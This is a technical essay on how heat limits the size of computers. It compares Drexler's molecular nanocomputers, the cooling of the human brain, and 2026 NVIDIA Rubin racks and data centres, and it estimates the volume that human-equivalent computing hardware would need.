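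This works for wires about as thick as nerve fibres. The wires in the volume budget are a hundred times thinner and ten times shorter, so their resistance is a thousand times as high. At the same current they would give off 25 million times the brain's heat, or 375 megawatts. The argument probably still holds, because thinner and shorter wires also store less charge and so need less current to reach the same voltage. A current five times smaller would reduce the heat to 15 megawatts, and Drexler expected the wiring's capacitance to be far lower than in the brain.

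Drexler also compared a neuron with a switch. A neuron uses more than a billion electronvolts each time it fires. He calculated that a tiny mechanical relay could switch in under a nanosecond using less than a hundred electronvolts, which is ten million times less. That ratio overstates the relay's advantage, because one firing neuron sends signals to thousands of synapses and the device needs a switch for each. If 10^11 neurons share 10^15 synapses, the brain uses about 100,000 electronvolts per synapse, a thousand times more than the relay. Even so, the switches would need only about 15 kilowatts.

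Neither comparison covers the nanocomputers. If they used all 15 megawatts, each could use 15 nanowatts. At the efficiency of the processor that Drexler designed a few years later, that is enough for 250 million instructions per second. Since the machine runs a million times as fast as a brain, each synapse gets 250 instructions per second of brain time. That may be enough to track slow chemical changes, but not for a detailed simulation. Assuming a millionfold increase in power looks pessimistic for the wires and switches, and about right, or even optimistic, for the computers that fill most of the space.

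### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler worked out the design of the later processor in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). It computes with knobbed rods about a nanometre wide that slide back and forth. Where two rods cross, the position of the first determines whether its knob blocks the second. Each crossing works as a logic gate, and enough of these gates can carry out any calculation.

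Freitas estimates that electronic parts could switch 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as moving rods of similar size, because electrons are much lighter than atomic nuclei. But engineers can understand and model rods more easily, which matters for a machine that nobody can yet build and test.

The processor is the million-gate computer whose 60 nanowatts of heat served as a guide to Van De Walker's machine. It also has 10,000 registers, each of which stores one bit, and it carries out about 10^9 operations per second. Freitas gives its size as a cube 400 nanometres on a side, or 0.064 cubic microns, about 200 times the volume Drexler allowed for each nanocomputer in 1986. At 16 cubic nanometres per gate and 40 per register, the gates and registers fill only a quarter of the cube. The rest holds the other machinery, including a flywheel that stores energy between strokes.

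Most of the nanocomputer's heat seems to come from erasing information. A gate releases 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, over 200 times less than the Landauer limit, because it erases nothing and the rods return most of their energy when they slide back. Resetting a register erases a bit and releases about as much heat as the limit requires. At a billion cycles per second, the million gates together give off 13 nanowatts, and the 10,000 registers give off 29 nanowatts if each resets once per cycle.

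The whole processor releases 6 × 10^-17 joules per operation, about 20,000 times the Landauer limit and about 17,000 times less than a picojoule. Its parts are so small and work so fast that its power density is still close to a megawatt per cubic centimetre.

A single processor in still water would warm by only 0.03 kelvin, according to the same formula that applies to Van De Walker's speck. About 60,000 of them packed together would form a ball 20 microns across, the size of a living cell, and warm by 50 kelvin. A larger ball would need coolant flowing through it.

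### Melting ice as a coolant

*Nanosystems* includes a design for branching pipes, which bring coolant in through a few wide channels and divide until they reach every part of the machine. It sizes them by Murray's law, originally a rule about blood vessels. Where a pipe divides, the cubes of the radii of the branches should add up to the cube of the radius of the pipe that feeds them. This keeps down the combined cost of pumping the fluid and giving up space to it. (How much such pipes help depends on the size of the machine, and buildings full of computers gain less from them than a cubic centimetre does.)

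The coolant is a slurry of ice. As Freitas describes it, Drexler proposed to enclose particles of ice less than a micron across in shells and suspend them in a thin liquid with a low freezing point, such as a light hydrocarbon. The shells' surfaces keep the particles from clumping. The shells also have to flex, because water expands when it freezes and each particle repeatedly melts and refreezes.

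A cubic centimetre of ice absorbs 306 joules as it melts, about seven times the 42 joules that the same volume of water absorbs when it warms by 10 kelvin. The water in the coffee mug absorbs nearly as much as the ice, about 300 joules per cubic centimetre, but it has to warm by 72 kelvin to do so. Ice stays at its melting point until it has all melted, so the coolant can leave the machine almost as cold as it entered, and the parts near the outlet run no hotter than the others. Water would absorb 2,170 joules per cubic centimetre by boiling, but at ordinary pressure it boils only at 100 degrees Celsius, and the steam takes up far more room than the liquid.

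Other designers have borrowed the idea. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a proposed molecular factory that uses the same coolant both to remove heat and to deliver the molecules it builds with.

### How much of a cubic centimetre can compute

Drexler calculated that this system could remove about 100 kilowatts of heat from a machine of one cubic centimetre while keeping it at 300 kelvin. The figure comes from a list of capabilities at the start of *Nanosystems*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reproduced the list in a review of the field from about 2015. A slide titled *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* gives the capacity of the same scheme as 10 kilowatts per square centimetre, or 60 kilowatts over the six faces of a one-centimetre cube. The two figures are close enough for an estimate of this kind.

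If the slurry is half ice, 100 kilowatts melts the ice in 650 cubic centimetres of slurry per second. Through pipes that take up a quarter of one face of the cube, the slurry would have to move at about 26 metres per second. This is much slower than the flow Freitas reports, which is near the speed of sound (over 1,000 metres per second in most liquids).

Each processor uses 60 nanowatts, so 100 kilowatts can run 1.7 trillion of them at full speed. They would fill 0.11 cubic centimetres, or about a ninth of the cube. Packed solid, the cube would hold nearly 16 trillion processors, but they would give off almost a megawatt and leave no way in for the coolant. So even in Drexler's design, with the best cooling he could devise, eight ninths of the cube has to be left free of processors. That is still a much larger share for processors than in the coffee mug, where the parts take up a three-hundredth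 of the space.

The 1.7 trillion processors carry out a total of 1.7 × 10^21 instructions per second. Drexler also lists compact computers that reach 10^21, so he probably derived that figure from the cooling too. A cubic inch at the same density would carry out 2.7 × 10^22, about a fortieth of what Kurzweil claimed for a cubic inch of nanotubes.

If one instruction counts as one operation, reaching Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations per second would take 100 million processors, which would give off 6 watts of heat. The processors alone would fill 0.0064 cubic millimetres. With room for cooling at 100 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, they would need 0.06 cubic millimetres, a cube 0.4 millimetres on a side. Human-equivalent hardware, not counting its main memory, would then be only slightly larger than a grain of salt.

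Heat would limit a laptop in the same way. In the 2006 edition of his first book, Drexler predicts that a desktop factory could make laptops with a billion processors each. A billion rod-logic processors would take up less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre, so a laptop has room for vastly more. But they would give off 60 watts, about as much heat as a laptop can comfortably get rid of.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

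Nobody has built either machine. Molecular technology has advanced a great deal since 1986, but mostly through chemistry, proteins and DNA in solution rather than rigid machines assembled atom by atom. Researchers have used microscope probes to pick up single atoms and put them down again. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, finds the book's mathematics sound enough to be interesting, even if real devices turn out slower or weaker. He also finds that only a handful of relevant experiments exist, and that nobody has yet built even a motor atom by atom.

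A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined Drexler's calculations in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaws but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or thermodynamic efficiency of such systems. Efficiency matters most here because it determines the energy per operation. At a picojoule per operation, Drexler's cubic centimetre could do 10^17 operations per second, Bostrom's estimate for one brain, if it could still shed 100 kilowatts. With 100 watts of cooling, it could do 10^14, Moravec's estimate.

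## The human brain as a cooled computer

Drexler took his starting figure of 15 watts from the brain, which is liquid-cooled. Arterial blood enters it at body temperature, picks up heat from the tissue and leaves through the jugular veins slightly warmer. The heart pumps the blood, and the skin and lungs release the heat into the air. People sometimes treat the brain's size as evidence of how small an equally capable machine could be, so it matters whether heat influenced that size.

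### The brain's thermal figures

The brain gets nearly all its energy from reactions that use oxygen, so physiologists can calculate its heat output from the oxygen it takes out of the blood. *Cerebral oxygenation and hyperthermia* gives a rate of 3 to 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams of tissue, which releases about 10 watts per kilogram. A 1.4-kilogram brain gives off about 14 watts at that rate, close to the 15 watts Hofman (2014) uses in *Evolution of the human brain*. *Heat, Hydration and the Human Brain, Heart and Skeletal Muscles* puts the brain's share of the body's metabolism at about 20 percent, which gives the familiar figure of 20 watts if a resting body gives off 100 watts. The same review puts blood flow to the brain at 750 millilitres per minute.

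| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Power | 14 to 20 watts |
| Volume | 1.4 litres |
| Power density | 10 to 14 watts per litre |
| Heat flux through the outside of a ball of this volume | 0.02 to 0.03 watts per square centimetre |
| Blood flow | 12.5 cubic centimetres per second |
| Temperature rise of the blood | 0.3 to 0.4 kelvin |

The last line comes from the usual formula for a flowing coolant, taking the heat needed to warm a cubic centimetre of blood by 1 kelvin as about 3.8 joules. Brain tissue has about ten times the power density of the rest of the body, but only about a seventieth of the 1 kilowatt per litre that a moderately well-cooled computer can sustain.

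Even this little heat would be fatal without blood to carry it away. Brain tissue conducts heat about as poorly as water, so by conduction alone the centre of a 20-watt brain would be 22 kelvin hotter than its surface. Blood vessels prevent this by branching into every part of the tissue. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Thermal Regulation of the Brain*, cite an estimate of 250 square centimetres of contact between fluid and tissue per gram of brain. That is 35 square metres for the whole brain, so each square centimetre has to transfer less than a ten-thousandth of a watt. According to Hofman, the vessels take up only about 4 percent of the brain's volume.

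The brain gets far more blood than cooling requires. If the blood could warm by 10 kelvin, a twenty-fourth of the flow would be enough. The tissue needs the rest for oxygen, and this limits how hot it can get. Figures in *Brain strain* (Vrdoljak, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) imply that each millilitre of arterial blood carries about 0.2 millilitres of oxygen. Using up a millilitre of oxygen releases about 20 joules, so the oxygen in a millilitre of blood can produce only about 4 joules of heat, enough to warm that blood by about 1 kelvin. The brain uses about a third of the oxygen, so its blood warms by about a third of a kelvin. This calculation doesn't depend on the brain's size, and any tissue that gets its oxygen from blood also gets nearly enough coolant.

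Measured brains run warmer than this suggests. In 114 patients with head injuries, brain temperature averaged 38.5 degrees Celsius and body temperature 37.5, according to *A daily temperature rhythm in the human brain predicts survival*. Rzechorzek and O'Neill (2023), in *Healthy human brains have a daily heatwave*, describe magnetic resonance measurements of 40 healthy adults, whose brains ranged from 36.1 to 40.9 degrees while their mouths never exceeded 37.0. Temperatures within the brain differed by 2.4 degrees, and the thalamus, near the centre, was the hottest part measured.

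Some of these gaps are easy to explain, because the mouth is cooler than arterial blood and the outer layers of the brain lose heat through the skull. But a healthy brain at 40.9 °C in a person without a fever is hard to reconcile with the ceiling of 1 kelvin. Either the method exaggerates the extremes, or heat passes between neighbouring vessels in ways the simple calculation leaves out.

### Whether heat limits brain size or firing rates

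Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, modelled brain heating starting from individual neurons. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in, and pumps in its membrane use energy to push them out again. This pumping is the brain's main source of heat. Thinner fibres have more membrane per unit of volume, so in Karbowski's model, halving their diameter doubles the temperature difference between brain and blood.

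He then calculated how thin the fibres could be before the deep brain became 5 kelvin hotter than the blood, which would bring it to about 42°C, where permanent damage begins. Even at the firing rate that produces the most heat, the limit was about 0.05 microns, while real fibres average about 0.45. For axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, heat alone would allow a width of 0.026 microns, but they need to be at least 0.06 microns wide for structural reasons and 0.1 microns wide to keep noise from corrupting their signals.

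Firing rates have room to spare too. In the model, faster firing never makes the human brain more than about 0.6 kelvin warmer than its blood. At very high rates sodium builds up inside the cells, and the pumps, already near their top speed, do less work on each ion. Karbowski estimates that human neurons actually fire about 1.7 times per second on average, and mouse neurons 6.2 times. (The human figure is much closer to Tegmark's one signal per second than to Bostrom's hundred.)

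The model includes only the pumps in the grey matter, which give off 5.5 watts in a human brain, so it understates the total heat by a factor of about three. Including the rest would reduce the margin but not eliminate it. Karbowski also found that deep-brain temperature hardly depends on the brain's volume, and concluded that brains could in principle weigh more than 5 kilograms, the weight of the largest known brain.

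Hofman similarly cites other theoretical work suggesting that heat and energy supply are unlikely to constrain the human brain until it is at least ten times its present size. He expects wiring to impose a limit at a much smaller size. As primate brains get larger, long-distance fibres take up a growing share of the volume and signals take longer to cross the brain. He extrapolates that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size.

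The best-known argument on the other side is the radiator hypothesis, which the anthropologist Dean Falk put forward in 1990. She proposed that human ancestors evolved a network of veins that helped cool the brain, which removed a thermal limit on its growth. Wang and colleagues also think that the brain's ability to regulate its temperature may limit its size and capacity.

The anatomy gives the hypothesis some support. *Brain Temperature* describes how cool blood from the scalp can enter the skull through small veins in the bone. But humans lack the carotid rete, a mesh of fine arteries in which sheep and cats cool the blood on its way to the brain. Wang and colleagues note that where human arteries do run close to cooler veins, little heat passes between them because the contact is short, the arteries are wide and the blood moves quickly.

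Brains also seem to tolerate heat better than people once believed. Goats survived an hour at a brain temperature of 42.5 degrees with no apparent harm, according to *Body water conservation through selective brain cooling by the carotid rete*. The blood supply that cools the brain also kept up as human brains grew. Seymour, Bosiocic and Snelling (2016), in *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster*, measured the holes through which the carotid arteries entered the skulls of 11 ancestral species. They found that blood flow rose as the 1.41 power of brain volume, so a brain three times as large received nearly five times as much blood. The extra blood probably supported a higher metabolic rate, but it would also have carried off the extra heat.

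Brains overheat mainly when the body can't shed its own heat and the arterial blood arrives too warm. During hard exercise in extreme heat, blood flow to the brain falls by about 20 percent and heat removal by about 30 percent, according to *Physiological Function during Exercise and Environmental Stress in Humans*. Warming also speeds up the brain tissue's metabolism, by about 45 percent between 38 and 42 degrees according to Vrdoljak and colleagues. If heat ever limited human brain size, the limit was probably how well the skin could cool a body running in the sun. In a computer's terms, the brain has a device volume of 1.4 litres, but its system volume includes a share of the heart, lungs and skin.

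### Cannell's argument that cooling resists miniaturisation

In *Brain Efficiency*, the blogger Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a computer of its kind, which would leave AI hardware less room to improve quickly once it matched the brain. Most of the post is about energy, but Cannell also uses the minimum volume of synapses and wiring to estimate that the brain is probably about ten times wider than it needs to be, and at most a hundred times wider. He argues that cooling is part of the reason it hasn't shrunk.

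If a brain were made X times smaller in each direction while keeping all its neurons and synapses, its wires would be X times shorter and give off X times less heat. The synapses would do the same work and give off the same heat. The brain's outer surface would shrink by a factor of X², so the heat flux through it would rise by a factor of X for the wiring and X² for the synapses.

Cannell calculated the brain's temperature using the formula for a black surface that loses heat only by radiation. Assuming that 10 watts leave through 0.01 square metres, the formula gives about 364 kelvin, or 91 degrees Celsius. At the same power, he got about 1,180 kelvin for a brain ten times smaller in each dimension and about 3,750 kelvin for one a hundred times smaller.

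The assumed area of 0.01 square metres, a square 10 centimetres on a side, is too small. A ball with the volume of a brain has a surface of 0.06 square metres. With that area and 20 watts, a brain that radiated into empty space would settle at about 3 degrees Celsius. In a room with walls at 20 degrees, it would reach about 66 degrees, which is still fatal but no longer near boiling.

### Wentworth's objection and Cannell's reply

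John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to using the radiation formula at all, because brains and chips lose heat by contact with something cooler. He proposed using the law of conduction instead. If a brain shrinks by half, its wires give off half the heat through a quarter of the area, so the flux doubles. But the heat also has half as far to go, so the same temperature difference drives twice the flux. These effects cancel out, so Wentworth concluded that shrinking might not require a larger temperature difference, although he said he wasn't confident that the distances would scale so neatly. He added that engineers could use a much colder coolant, such as liquid nitrogen.

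His formula assumes that all the heat comes from wires. Once the synapses are included, the two models give different results for a brain that shrinks by a factor of X.

| Source of heat | Total heat | Flux through the surface | Temperature difference, by conduction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | falls by X | rises by X | unchanged |
| Synapses | unchanged | rises by X² | rises by X |

Cannell replied that he had used the radiation temperature only to illustrate what would happen without active cooling. He also thought conduction was the wrong model. Each drop of coolant can absorb only a limited amount of heat, and he argued that the maximum coolant flow into a machine grows with its surface area. Halving the machine's width would then cut the cooling to a quarter, while the heat it produces would fall by half at most.

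He conceded that the brain is nowhere near the limits of active cooling technology, but thought this mostly irrelevant because pumping a coolant takes energy and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. Wentworth answered that machines don't share an animal's energy limits. The organiser of a prize contest about the whole post later gave awards to four other participants for new technical arguments, according to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

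### A brain one tenth as wide

The table below keeps the power at 20 watts for every size, which is unfavourable to small sizes because it ignores any power saved by shorter wires. The last two lines give the temperature difference between the centre and the surface if no coolant flows inside.

| | Real brain | One tenth as wide | One hundredth as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 14 centimetres | 1.4 centimetres | 1.4 millimetres |
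| Watts per cubic centimetre | 0.014 | 14 | 14,000 |
| Watts per square centimetre of surface | 0.033 | 3.3 | 330 |
| Difference if made of brain tissue | 22 kelvin | 220 kelvin | 2,200 kelvin |
| Difference if made of silicon | 0.08 kelvin | 0.8 kelvin | 8 kelvin |

At one tenth of the width, the heat flux is 3.3 watts per square centimetre, far below what liquid-cooled chips sustain. Water pumped past the outside could remove the heat if the surface were about 3 kelvin warmer than the water. A silicon machine of this size would need no internal cooling channels. Half a cubic centimetre of water per second would carry off the heat while warming by 10 kelvin.

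Cannell's own assumption, that coolant flow falls with the surface area, leads to much the same result. It gives the small brain a hundredth of the real one's flow, or 0.125 cubic centimetres per second. Water entering at 20 degrees would leave at about 58, which is acceptable for a chip. Blood entering at 37 would have to leave at 79 to remove the same heat. A living brain would suffocate before it got that hot, because so little blood carries only enough oxygen to produce half a watt. This limit doesn't apply to a machine that gets its energy through a wire.

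The energy needed for pumping isn't much of an obstacle either. At normal blood pressure, pushing blood through the brain takes about 0.17 watts of mechanical power, less than 1 percent of what the brain uses. Pumping the small machine's half a cubic centimetre of water per second would take about 0.05 watts, even at a pressure of one atmosphere.

Cannell was therefore right about how the flux scales and that it must eventually stop the shrinking. At one hundredth of the width, the machine would have to shed 330 watts per square centimetre. The fastest ordinary water cooling could only just manage that, with a temperature difference of about 33 kelvin at the surface. So heat becomes a serious constraint near the bottom of his size range, in a ball about five times as wide as a grain of salt. Wentworth was right that the radiation formula doesn't apply and that engineers have far better cooling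 available than animals do, but wrong to suggest that shrinking might not make cooling harder, since the synapses would still produce the same amount of heat.

The brain's volume is thus a poor guide to the minimum volume of a computer. Its power is more useful, because the minimum volume depends on the total heat, which for the brain is about 20 watts however its operations are counted. A machine that did the brain's work as efficiently would need at least 20 cubic centimetres if cooling removed 1 watt per cubic centimetre, and 0.2 cubic centimetres if it removed 100. The main difficulty is matching that efficiency. If the brain does 10^15 operations per second, each takes 0.02 picojoules, about a fiftieth of what recent AI chips use for a low-precision operation.

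## AI accelerators and server racks in 2026

AI chips also give off enough heat per square centimetre to boil living tissue in under a second. Earlier, designers could shrink transistors for about thirty years without having to remove much more heat from the same area of chip.

### The end of voltage scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the arithmetic. Suppose each new generation of transistors is κ times smaller in each direction, where κ is typically 1.4. Then κ² times as many logic gates fit on the same area, and each can switch κ times as fast. The wires are κ times shorter, which reduces their capacitance (the charge they store per volt) by a factor of κ. If designers also lower the voltage by κ, the power per unit of area is

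gates × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1.

Each generation therefore had twice as many gates, running 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat. (Real chips did get hotter, partly because designers raised clock rates faster than this.)

The scheme depends on lowering the voltage, which stalled at around 1 volt in the mid-2000s because transistors leak. A transistor turns off when its control voltage drops well below a threshold. Designers have to lower that threshold along with the supply voltage to avoid losing speed, but each tenth of a volt off the threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak through a transistor that is switched off.

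At constant voltage, the same product is κ², so the power per unit of area doubles with every generation. Holding the clock rate constant as well reduces the growth to a factor of κ. Even then, after four generations, a chip with the same cooling could run only about a quarter of its gates at once. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon". In practice, the problem was not quite as severe, because voltages kept falling slowly and cooling improved. Designers also used the extra area for memory, which gives off relatively little heat, and for specialised circuits that run only when a program needs them.

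AI accelerators are highly specialised and get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large tables of low-precision numbers. The newest from NVIDIA, the leading maker, is the Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit). In training, it does 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as its predecessor, Blackwell, but its ordinary 64-bit speed has fallen from 40 to 33 trillion operations per second. Software runs large 64-bit calculations on the low-precision circuits by combining many low-precision steps.

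### The Rubin chip and its rack

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two processor dies. Each die is about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print, so the two together cover about 16 square centimetres. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in the performance comparisons in its June 2026 datasheet. If all of that heat leaves through the two dies, the heat flux is about 112 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times that of a kitchen hotplate. The true average is somewhat lower because the memory beside the dies gives off part of the heat, but the flux is above average at the busiest spots on a die.

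The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 of these GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives its dimensions as 1.2 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres, or 1,656 litres. The cooling system in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kilowatts per rack, which is 137 watts per litre. The GPUs account for 130 kilowatts of this at 1,800 watts each. The rest covers the other processors, the network switches and some margin.

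NVIDIA specifies 40,000 GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. They would fill 556 racks, which could draw 126 megawatts if they all reached 227 kilowatts at once. Software therefore has to ration the electricity, much as a chip with dark silicon has to ration power among its circuits.

Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, is due in the second half of 2027 and will use 600 kilowatts, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. iXBT's *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026) gives about 120 kilowatts for a Blackwell rack and 40 for one from the previous generation. iXBT also says Kyber has 576 accelerators, but that is the number of processor dies. The rack has 144 GPUs with four dies each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*.

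Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* gives an expected power of 3,600 watts for each of the new GPUs. That is twice as much as Rubin, but each GPU also has twice as much silicon, so the heat flux stays at about 112 watts per square centimetre. Kyber produces more heat because it puts more silicon into a rack. Its announced speed is 5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, four times that of the current rack for about 2.6 times the power, so the energy per operation should fall from 0.18 to 0.12 picojoules.

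### From air to water

Cooling the Vera Rubin rack with fans would be close to impossible. If air warmed by 15 kelvin passing through the rack, removing 227 kilowatts would take 12.6 cubic metres of air per second. Spread over the entire front of the rack, the air would move at 9 metres per second. But the equipment blocks most of the front, and if only a quarter is open, the air has to move at 36 metres per second, which is hurricane force. Accelerating the air to that speed takes about 10 kilowatts, not counting friction. Water that warms by the same 15 kelvin only has to flow at 3.6 litres per second, which a pipe 5 centimetres wide can carry.

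Blackwell racks still use both water and air for cooling. In Lenovo's version of the GB300 NVL72, water removes 118 kilowatts of heat and air removes 18. Eight small fans in each of 18 trays move the air, spinning at up to 34,000 revolutions per minute, and Lenovo estimates the noise behind the rack at 92 decibels.

Lenovo also lists the water flow the rack needs at different supply temperatures. The last two columns below follow from its flow and pressure figures, assuming the water absorbs 118 kilowatts.

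| Water enters at | Flow | Water leaves at | Power needed to push it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 litres per minute | 54 °C | 16 watts |
| 35 °C | 89 litres per minute | 54 °C | 50 watts |
| 45 °C | 177 litres per minute | 55 °C | 370 watts |

The water leaves at nearly the same temperature in every case, presumably because that is as hot as it can get without overheating the chips. Warm supply water heats up less, so the rack needs three times as much of it, and pumping it through takes over 20 times the power. But the pumping power, 370 watts, is still less than 0.3 percent of what the rack uses.

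Sites that use warm coolant can often do without refrigeration. Rubin systems have no fans and accept coolant at up to 45°C (Parker, 2026, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*). Outdoor air is cooler than that almost everywhere, so the heat can pass into it through dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. The chips can cope with the warm water because most GPUs can run at up to 90 or 100°C, according to the research engineer Aovi Deshpande.

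NVIDIA estimates that a 2-gigawatt site with dry coolers uses 54 million litres less water a day than one with evaporative cooling towers. That is plausible because evaporating that much water would absorb about 1.5 gigawatts of heat. TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* adds that sites may still need mechanical cooling in extreme heat.

### From a chip to a building

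This calculation uses 10^15 operations per second as human-equivalent, the speed Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough. Rubin's peak speed is 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10^15 for 4-bit numbers, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the work. Real programs run well below the peak, mostly because data don't arrive fast enough. The calculation assumes the chip does useful work at 40 percent of its peak speed, which would be a good result for training a large model, and draws full power the whole time.

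One chip does 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Human-equivalent hardware, at 10^15 operations per second, needs five eighths of a chip and draws about 1.1 kilowatts, or 1.1 picojoules per operation. The dies are about 0.8 millimetres thick, so that much of a chip has a volume of 0.8 cubic centimetres.

The next level is the server, a flat tray that slides into the rack. Lenovo's GB300 tray holds four GPUs and has a volume of 14.6 litres. GIGABYTE's Vera Rubin tray has the same height and number of GPUs, so its volume is probably similar.

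Estimating the building's volume takes more guesswork. Supermicro plans 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs, which fill 16 racks. According to GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, every 8 computing racks come with 12 more for management, so 16 would need 24. If each of the 40 racks, with its share of the aisles, takes up 3 square metres of floor under a 4-metre ceiling, the computer hall fills 480 cubic metres. Five 1-megawatt dry coolers would add 385 cubic metres if each is as big as a 40-foot shipping container, which is 77 cubic metres. If the transformers, batteries and backup generators need as much room as the computer hall, the total is about 1,350 cubic metres.

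| Level | Volume for 10^15 operations per second | Power | Growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | 0.8 cubic centimetres | 1.1 kilowatts | |
| Server tray | 2.3 litres | 1.1 to 2.0 kilowatts | 3,000 times |
| Rack | 14 litres | 2.0 kilowatts | 6 times |
| Building with cooling plant | 730 litres | 2.7 kilowatts | 50 times |

The volume grows nearly a millionfold from chip to building. Every volume and power figure in the table would be 4.4 times smaller with 8-bit numbers and almost 9 times smaller with 4-bit numbers. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't determine which format to use, because nobody knows how precise the brain's operations are.

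Cooling accounts for only part of the 3,000-fold increase in volume per chip. In the tray, water flows through cold plates, which are hollow metal blocks pressed against the chips. If the plates and pipes take up a litre per tray, cooling alone increases the volume per chip about 200 times. Memory, processors, network adapters, drives and circuit boards account for the rest.

Power supplies take up more room in a rack than pumps do. The Vera Rubin rack has 48 slots of equal height, of which 18 hold computing trays, 9 hold the switches that connect the GPUs and 12 hold power supplies. In Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*, an older rack, a pump unit that can handle 250 kilowatts fits into 4 slots. The Vera Rubin rack's power supplies are bulky partly because they can deliver 440 kilowatts, nearly twice what the rack needs. HPE similarly advises customers to provide 192 kilowatts for a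 GB300 rack that nominally uses 132. The equipment in the slots fills little more than a third of the rack's volume, and the rest is frame, cables, pipes, connectors and empty space.

The building's 730 litres divide up as follows.

| Use | Litres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing racks | 14 | 2% |
| Management racks | 22 | 3% |
| Aisles and space above the racks | 225 | 31% |
| Power equipment | 260 | 36% |
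| Dry coolers | 209 | 29% |

The aisles are mainly for repairs. A GB300 tray is 77 centimetres long and weighs 29 kilograms, and Lenovo says a technician working alone needs a lift to handle it. The aisle in front of the rack therefore needs enough room to pull the tray out and manoeuvre the lift.

Even without counting the power supply and the aisles, the dry coolers take up about 14 times as much space as the racks they serve. When Michel estimated in 2012 that up to 96 percent of a computer's volume was used to transport heat, much of that volume was inside the machine. Liquid cooling has since moved most of it outdoors, and a Vera Rubin rack itself takes up only 14 of the 730 litres.

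### Data centres in shipping containers

A data centre can be much more compact if nobody has to walk around in it. *Modular, Agile and Sustainable AI Datacenters*, from the University of California, Davis, describes a design with 1.5 megawatts of computing in the volume of a 40-foot container. It consists of two 20-foot containers joined together and needs no water supply or other facilities, which implies that the volume includes the cooling equipment.

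The design has a single loop of liquid. According to UC Davis, the liquid picks up heat in copper cold plates with thousands of microscopic 3D-printed pins, then flows through a polymer heat exchanger full of very fine channels, where it releases the heat to outdoor air. If the air warms by 15 kelvin, the fans have to move about 83 cubic metres of it every second, slightly more than the container's volume. Spread across one long side of the container, that flow is a breeze of less than 3 metres per second.

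Using a model, UC Davis estimates that cooling would use 2.1 percent as much power as the computers when it is 40 degrees outside. That is about 32 kilowatts, which is plausible because it is enough to drive the air against a pressure of nearly 400 pascals. The team has built only laboratory-scale heat exchangers, whose measured heat transfer differed from the predictions by 5.7 percent on average.

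The Vera Rubin rack uses 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, so 1.5 megawatts would run about 480 GPUs. Human-equivalent hardware, computing with 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, would then take up about 100 litres including its cooling, a seventh of its share of the conventional building's volume.

NVIDIA has a commercial design of about the same size. Infobae's *Nvidia reduce de seis meses a 14 días el tiempo de instalación* (2026) reports that each DSX POD container holds 504 Rubin GPUs in seven racks and weighs about 28 tonnes. At 227 kilowatts per rack, it would give off 1.6 megawatts of heat. The racks fill 15 percent of the container, but NVIDIA expects customers to connect it to power and cooling at a prepared site. Dry coolers of the size assumed above would take up more than one and a half times the container's volume outside it. If UC Davis's design works as modelled, it would fit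 nearly the same amount of computing, with its cooling, into less than half the combined volume of NVIDIA's container and coolers. The first DSX PODs are due in early 2027.

### The hardware behind a leading model

Uncertainty about the brain affects all these human-equivalent volumes, but not the size of the machines that run today's best AI models. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a Vera Rubin NVL72 running OpenAI's workloads in July 2026.

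Memory determines the size of the smallest machine that can run such a model. Companies seldom reveal how large their best models are, but NVIDIA assumed 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, in one of its projections. At 4 bits each, they take up 5 terabytes. Rubin GPUs have 288 gigabytes of memory each, so the model would need 18 of them, or a quarter of a rack, with hardly any memory left for conversations. That quarter of a rack takes up 410 litres and draws 57 kilowatts, not counting the building.

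Thousands of people can share a machine like this. NVIDIA's datasheet has a chart for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, that plots a rack's total output against the speed each user gets. User speeds range from about 50 to 450 tokens (word fragments) per second, and the output scale goes up to 5 million tokens per second per megawatt. If a rack produced 1 million tokens per second per megawatt and each user got 50 tokens per second, it could serve about 4,500 people at once. Each person's share would be 50 watts of power and 0.36 litres of the rack's volume, slightly more than a drinks can holds.

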